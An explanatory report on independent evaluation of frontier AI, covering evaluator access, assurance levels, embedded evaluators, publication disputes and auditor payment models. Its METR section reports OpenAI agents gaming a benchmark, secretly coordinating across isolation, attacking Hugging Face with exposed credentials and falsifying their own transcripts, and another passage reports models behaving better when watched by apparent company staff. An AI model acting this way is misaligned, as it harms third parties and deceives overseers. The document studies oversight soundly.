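The institute is part of the government's science and technology department, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres and closer work with the institute. These interests could make officials more reluctant to publish a harsh report on OpenAI's next model.

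CAISI, the American institute, is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, but the European Commission has had the legal power since August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it.

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Department of Commerce used export controls against Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Anthropic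 withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. CAISI cannot block a release, but it is part of the department that used export controls against Anthropic. A developer could reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined a voluntary test.

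Outsiders cannot tell how the Trump administration's AI testing framework works. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy about tests for weapons or hacking is sensible. The rules on who gets tested, what counts as a failure and whether anyone publishes the result are much less sensitive, and without knowing them the public cannot distinguish a technical objection from a political one.

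The government also uses the models it tests. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An official might therefore want the government to have a model with strong hacking abilities but want to keep it from everyone else. This bias differs from a vendor's and could make a government tester either harsher or more lenient.

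### What evaluators can see

An evaluator with unrestricted access to the wrong material may learn less than one with restricted access to the right material. The table shows what conclusions different kinds of access can support.

| What the evaluator can use | What it can help to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released version responds to ordinary users | Abilities that safety filters hide, and models the company uses only internally |
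| Unreleased model through an outside connection | What the model can do before the public gets it | Whether the company will release the same version |
| Version without safety filters, and the model's written reasoning | How dangerous the model could be if the filters failed, and whether it mentions that it is being tested | Whether the written reasoning matches what drives its behaviour |
| Model internals, such as weights and activity during a task | Whether the model represents something it does not mention in its answers | What many of the internal patterns mean, since the methods are immature |
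| Staff, internal records and live systems | How the company uses, monitors and restrains its models | Anything that staff do not mention or the company does not record |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents they were using inside their own companies. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The main finding, which no test of a public product could have supported, was that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

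An evaluator with access to staff and records may still have to rely on what the company says. For its first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees. The answers, both written and from interviews, are first-party evidence even though an outsider collected them. They are much stronger evidence if the evaluator can compare them with logs or run the same system itself.

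Some models also make testing harder by behaving differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a test in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer did. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

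### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. The levels depend on how much the auditor sees, how much of the company the audit covers and how many of the company's statements the auditor must take on trust.

- **AAL-1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The auditor gets some non-public information but still relies heavily on what the company provides.
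- **AAL-2** requires more access and less reliance on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects, with fewer assumptions left unchecked.
- **AAL-4** is continuous and can rule out deception by the company on any matter important enough to change the conclusion.

They judged AAL-1 to be the highest level that current practice reaches, and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and called for research and trials to change that. Several contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that would benefit from more auditing, but the low rating of existing work does not make those organisations look good.

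AAL-4 is very difficult to reach because an auditor can normally check only the systems and records it knows about. To rule out serious deception, the auditor would have to show that the company had no undisclosed training run, hidden copy of a model or second set of logs. A financial auditor can ask a company's bank to confirm a balance. AI auditors have few such outside sources, although electricity use or records from a computing supplier might one day serve a similar purpose.

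Evaluations later in 2026 went beyond AAL-1 in some respects, since evaluators examined live internal systems and questioned staff. They still did not reach AAL-2 for a whole company, because each project covered only one or two kinds of risk. The scale measures confidence in a finding, not whether the finding is favorable, so an excellent audit could conclude that a company's safeguards were poor.

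### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The hardest test of outside access so far came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. METR had already proposed close equivalents of six of the questions for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

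The first visit lasted two days. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The extra visits also let them correct mistakes. Until the third visit, for example, they had mistaken an agent's name for the name of a phase in the agents' project.

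OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

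Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and expected the scoring system to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so the system would have accepted the flags they generated.

Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool a check that did not exist. One agent handed out assignments, and others recruited agents that had little time left and pressed them to give up their own tasks for experiments that might help the group. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. One agent found exposed passwords or keys for the site on 10 July. The next day, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside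 their assigned tasks.

**Altered evidence.** Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or

96 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 7 per cent.

All the cases the investigators saw were small trials. They could not rule out more skilful alterations, since a successful one would be hard to notice. The agents' alterations seem to have been aimed at fooling the scoring system, not the human investigators, but investigators now have to ask whether the AI system they are studying has changed its own records.

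The team could not directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data or question the main model involved, an internal model that OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded events after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, and the use of unauthorised message boards during training since May.

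The investigation also could not establish how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder, METR had said before the work began that a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, and it thought this could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation gave the public a detailed account of what the agents did, but it did not determine whether they would do it again.

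There was so much material that the team had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which it called often unreliable. For some of this work it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym runs. That weakens technical independence in the IEEE sense. The model missed at least one case of tampering that the investigators knew about.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report describes. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's comments.

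METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and it admits that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The pressure did not depend on any threat from OpenAI, and a reader who checked only METR's funding would have missed it.

### The commitments of September 2026

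On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with the same kind of access as its own risk teams, partly so that others could verify a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised similar access. Both companies signed the White House accord later that month.

Accenture was Anthropic's first named partner for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

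The two companies were already business partners: in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. Accenture earns money by helping customers adopt AI, so a report that put customers off Claude could hurt its sales. This tie may matter more than the evaluation fee, and it is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that developers should do no other significant business with their evaluators. Accenture does bring knowledge of how large organisations use AI, which small research groups lack.

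On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator in the announcement and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

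### The dispute over publishing findings

Amodei reserved the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from the evaluators' reports, but promised not to remove findings for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving such a right at the outset meant having "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to become a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

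In October, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. Two publications three weeks later showed how much that promise meant in practice.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and it was able to publish this judgement even though it was awkward for the company.

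The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

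Anthropic's reason for hiding some of the evidence is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commerce if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. But much of the hidden evidence had more than one reasonable interpretation, according to METR, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can see METR's conclusion and roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot repeat the reasoning. An evaluator's freedom to publish its conclusion therefore gives outsiders less assurance when the evidence is ambiguous than when a single clear result supports the conclusion.

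A partial solution is to let a second evaluator read the complete report, who could then say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion without revealing that evidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

### The case for embedding evaluators

The best evidence for embedding evaluators is what they have found. In March, METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found new vulnerabilities. An outsider using a public product could not have tested either system.

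*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives further reasons to embed evaluators in AI companies. Evaluators on site can follow up an unexpected result by asking the engineer who built the system. After an incident, they can start work sooner if the two sides have already agreed on access. Sensitive material can stay in the company's offices, which matters because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

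Chiodo agrees that access to people matters most, since an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them may achieve nothing. He also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Six people could not match every role at a frontier company, so even excellent embedded evaluators will have to choose which risks to leave unexamined.

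### The case against

Chiodo worries mainly that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks may come to see the staff as friends, which would make criticism harder. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Banking offers some evidence for this concern. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks, where some of its examiners worked on site. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is a single recollection, but it came from inside a public authority with legal powers, which AI evaluators do not have.

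Kalkar and colleagues also object to embedding because people may neglect everyone else who depends on AI if they come to think of independent evaluation as work inside frontier companies on the companies' terms. This is an argument against relying only on embedded evaluators, since a hospital could still commission its own tests even if frontier companies had embedded evaluators.

Other industries manage some of these dangers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally limits each inspector to seven years at one site. Its rules require the plant to give them office space and immediate access. The inspectors work alongside the staff they watch, but the plant's owner can't choose them, cut their pay or remove them after a bad report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that AI evaluators work continuously, publish detailed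 reports at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body. Those terms would make it harder for a company to ignore a finding, but the company can still refuse to have evaluators unless a law or a binding contract secures their access.

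## Who should choose, pay and check the evaluator?

A legal right of access would stop developers from shutting evaluators out, but it would not settle who picks or pays them. A company that commissions an evaluation usually does both. This arrangement, called "auditee pays", gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes a report can hire somebody else next time.

### When leniency pays

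Suppose that a private laboratory tests the X-ray model from the hospital example and finds that it misses too many tumours. The laboratory can report this plainly, or it can word the report generously enough for the vendor to keep selling. Let V be the profit it expects from this vendor in future years, and q the extra chance of losing that business if the report is strict. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and L what the laboratory would then lose in fines, damages and other clients. Leniency pays when

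qV > pL.

In an invented example, the laboratory earns $200,000 a year from the vendor and expects five more years of work, so V is $1 million. If q is 60 per cent, p is 5 per cent and L is $5 million, a strict report costs the laboratory $600,000 on average and a lenient one costs $250,000. The table changes one term in this example at a time.

| Change | New value | Cost of strictness (qV) | Cost of leniency (pL) | Better-paid report |
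|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $600,000 | $250,000 | Lenient |
| Law doubles the penalty | L = $10 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | Lenient |
| Second laboratory repeats one test in five | p = 20% | $600,000 | $1 million | Strict |
| Outside body assigns the laboratory | q = 0 | $0 | $250,000 | Strict |
| Vendor doubles the fee | V = $2 million | $1.2 million | $250,000 | Lenient |
| Laboratory also sells the vendor advice | V = $3.3 million | $2 million | $250,000 | Lenient |

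Doubling the fee makes matters worse, because the laboratory has more to lose by annoying the vendor. A higher fee helps only if the vendor cannot withdraw it. The last row assumes that 70 per cent of the laboratory's profit from the vendor comes from advice. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) gives that figure for the share of large US accounting firms' profits that came from services other than auditing in 1999.

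The model leaves out honesty, which keeps many auditors strict even when leniency would earn them more. It also assumes that the laboratory ran the tests, but a laboratory that skips them saves money as well as pleasing the client.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to have technical qualifications, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off an auditor for false reports.

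*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

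- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

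The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| Late in the second year | Plants that chose their auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
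| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 points | About 5 points |

Where plants chose their auditors, 93 per cent of the auditors' readings for particles met the limit, compared with 41 per cent of the colleges' readings. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had chosen them, so more honest firms joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

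About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants and in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

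The four reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers had not randomised their timing. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat checks would be less effective if auditors still won clients by being lenient.

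An AI regulator could copy the assignment and payment rules fairly directly. Repeat checks would be harder because two competent teams may disagree about how to test a model for deception, while they can measure particles in a chimney with the same equipment. Gujarat's regulator also had power over polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at about a tenth of the plants. More truthful reports would probably have had less effect if nobody had been able to act on them. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an industry would accept a levy.

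### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The increase saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest. The effect was modest, but it appeared even though defaults eventually expose bad ratings.

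In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) interprets the change more favourably. He found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. He attributes this to the additional private information that an agency should get from a contract with the issuer. The higher ratings might then have been better informed as well as more generous. AI evaluators face the same trade-off between information and independence when a contract with a developer gives them deeper access.

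The stakes grew with the boom in mortgage-backed securities, which are built from home loans. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of them between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Over roughly the same period, the three largest agencies' annual revenue doubled from less than $3 billion to more than $6 billion, according to a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. A bank that created these securities and failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another.

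Senate investigators found that Moody's and S&P knew in 2006 that many risky mortgages were going unpaid, but kept giving safe ratings to securities tied to those mortgages for another six months, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. In the model's terms, V was very large, banks could easily take their business elsewhere, and exposure seemed unlikely while house prices were rising.

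The Dodd-Frank financial reform law of 2010 did little to change who pays credit rating agencies, as Banker & Tradesman's *Panel Credit Raters Triggered Financial Crisis* points out. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that changing who pays would not be enough to make ratings accurate. His argument has merit, because an agency with guaranteed fees has no reason to inflate a rating but also little reason to work hard on it. Gujarat's accuracy bonus dealt with this lack of incentive to work hard.

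### Auditors who do not know they are biased

In the model, leniency is a calculated choice. Moore and colleagues argue that few auditors are deliberately corrupt and that most bias is unconscious. People who want a particular conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. They can do this while sincerely believing they are being fair.

Moore and colleagues suggest that an auditor's compromises can build up year by year. An auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the fourth year the auditor and client may be hiding a clear violation together. This sequence is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

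Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors favour a company that hires them. The study had 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm each judge five ambiguous cases. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that a potential investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time, and the second 21 per cent.

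The cases were hypothetical, so no real fee depended on the answer. The participants also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". In later experiments, members of the public who had argued for one side of a deal still favoured that side in private estimates, even though they could earn a $3 bonus for accuracy. A larger bonus might have worked better.

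If much of the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will achieve less than the model predicts, because auditors who believe they are being fair don't expect to be caught. Removing the client's power to choose should still help, and so should repeat tests, which reveal an error whatever its cause. Disclosure is less reliable. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers sometimes gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest.

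They propose that an audit firm serve for a fixed period of perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss it, and that another firm then replace it. They admit that studies disagree about whether such rotation improves audits. In a published exchange, Nelson, another accounting researcher, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk.

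### Five other ways to pay

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Fund administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Developers may capture the fund |
| Review ordered by a regulator | Regulator, or the company with its approval | The company under review | Often starts after something has gone wrong |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Political pressure |
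| Insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer has little reason to look beyond the losses it covers |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and its donors, if the developer agrees | Donors | Developer still controls access |

**A pooled levy** comes closest to the Gujarat scheme. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest bodies in the field, receives about £66 million.

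Companies could capture such a fund by getting allies onto its board or by lobbying the politicians who set the levy. In 2000, US accounting firms lobbied against a plan by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to limit the consulting that auditors sold to their clients. Moore and colleagues report that 46 members of Congress called or wrote to the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, to question the plan, and some threatened the agency's funding. Levitt settled for a much weaker rule and later called this his biggest mistake as chairman. A levy fixed in law for several years would be harder to threaten than an annual budget.

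A voluntary fund needs no new law but depends on goodwill. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta for top-ups.

**Reviews ordered by a regulator** already exist in British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person", an independent expert, to examine a regulated firm such as a bank at the firm's expense. The authority can appoint the expert itself or approve one the firm appoints. A similar power over AI companies would suit incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, because the regulator could set the questions and the company could not decline the review. But the regulator has to suspect a problem first, and the review may take months. An expert the firm helps to choose may also hope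 for more work from it.

**Government testing** removes the fee, but the British and American institutes still face political pressures, and public pay scales make it hard for governments to compete with AI companies for experts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals for a single independent or semi-independent testing body, which would prevent developers from shopping around but would also make it hard to get a second opinion.

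**Insurers** have a financial reason to want accurate evaluations, since they pay claims when things go wrong. Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor, proposed in 2002 that companies should insure their financial statements and that the insurer should hire the auditor. A high premium would then warn investors that the insurer had doubts. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for an AI insurance company, consider insurers natural clients for AI auditors.

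Insurance works less well for very large harms. Suppose that an evaluation would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, but the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million. The evaluation is worth

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

to society, but only $100,000 to the insurer. The insurer might reasonably refuse to pay for it. Insurers may also exclude AI from their policies, which would remove their interest in testing it.

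**Philanthropy** lets an evaluator work without fees from the developer. But an evaluator that needs access to unreleased AI models, as METR does, still depends on the developer for it, so V in the model becomes the value of future access. Donors also influence which risks get attention, so problems that worry few of them, such as errors in benefits software, may get little testing.

### Who checks the evaluators?

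Somebody has to check finished evaluations, because an independently chosen evaluator can still do poor work. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but even a well-organised evaluator may do a poor job on a particular model.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created such a body for US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets standards for auditors and inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the files to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Those companies fund the board through compulsory fees but still choose their own auditors, so in the model the board raises p and L without changing q.

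There is reasonable evidence that the board's inspections improve audits. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux used a natural experiment, in which some countries did not let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Compared with auditors the board could not inspect, those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the board began inspecting the companies' auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study assigned inspections at random, and both measure audit quality indirectly.

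Inspections have not made poor audits rare. The board found at least one serious deficiency in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. The board also picks many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better than those it reviews.

Audit firms can also game inspections. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the board. Some of them then reviewed the files for those audits again. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Critics of AI evaluation worry about the same movement of staff, but in this case it was between the auditor and its inspector.

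The board answers to the SEC, which approves its budget and rules. Its political support can also weaken. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, but that provision did not become law.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body whose standards would need government approval. It would need good records to inspect, and the Illinois law's limits on note-taking could leave it without them. An inspector can tell from the files whether an evaluator followed its plan, but may have to repeat the test, as Gujarat's repeat checks did, to find out whether the result was right.

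### Separating the licence, the money and the test

Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed design of this kind in late 2026. A designation body would decide which organisations are qualified to do which kinds of work and would inspect some of their evaluations. A fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. The evaluator would test the product, and regulators, courts or buyers would decide what to do about the findings.

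For the X-ray model, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The vendor pays a fee that depends on the size and complexity of the job.
2. Qualified laboratories submit plans stating what they would test, how, and what access they need.
3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects technically weak plans and compares the cost of the rest.
4. The vendor may object that a laboratory has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick another one.
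5. The administrator pays the chosen laboratory as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
6. The designation body may review the finished evaluation, and a poor review counts against the laboratory when it next applies for work.

Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. A separate arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the vendor withheld important information, the laboratory could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the vendor could not pass by hiding data.

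This design includes most of what worked in Gujarat. It has no direct bonus for accuracy, but good reviews would bring more work, which could have a similar effect. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying evaluators more for finding more failures, since this would reward false alarms.

The separation is incomplete. The fund administrator would have its own governors but would sit within the designation body, so a company or politician who captured the larger organisation might influence both. The design also needs several institutions that do not yet exist, and building them would take time and staffing them with experts even longer. With only a few qualified laboratories, the committee might have little choice. No state audit law passed so far takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

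Assigning evaluators could also slow product releases. If the committee took two months to choose a laboratory, a developer that updates its model every two months would always be waiting. The administrator could avoid this by appointing a laboratory for a year or two at a time, but the laboratory would then have longer to grow close to the developer.

### The case for leaving the choice to the market

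A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick one that understands its product and agree on an evaluation date that suits both. Evaluators that compete for clients have a reason to develop faster and cheaper tests. Companies may also share more with an evaluator they trust, as Bonsall's account of credit ratings suggests. Paying evaluators from a central fund could sacrifice some of these benefits, and if the fund's administrator favoured the wrong methods, every company would have to use them.

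Supporters of this view also argue that reputation keeps evaluators honest. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, summarises the argument that an agency's whole business depends on investors' confidence, so no single fee is worth risking that confidence. But the study also cites evidence that who pays affects the average rating. Reputation also failed to keep auditors honest in Gujarat, where competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

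Reputation works best when the people who rely on a report can find out fairly soon whether it was right. A hospital that uses the X-ray model every day may notice within months that it misses more tumours than the laboratory reported, and other hospitals can then avoid that laboratory. But a report on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may be wrong for years without any visible result. By the time people learn of the mistake, the damage would be far greater than the evaluator's lost reputation.

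The market for evaluations works better when the buyer needs accurate results. A group of hospitals that hires a laboratory to test an AI that reads scans wants to know whether it misses tumours, whereas the vendor may prefer not to know. If hospitals or insurers chose the evaluator, evaluators would still compete, but vendors could not shop for a lenient one. This would not help people who are affected by AI but do not buy it, such as job applicants.

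Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model and ask for more research, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. New York City's bias audits of hiring software would be a convenient place to start. The city could assign auditors at random to half of the tools that already need an audit, let the vendors choose for the other half, and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the results from the original data.
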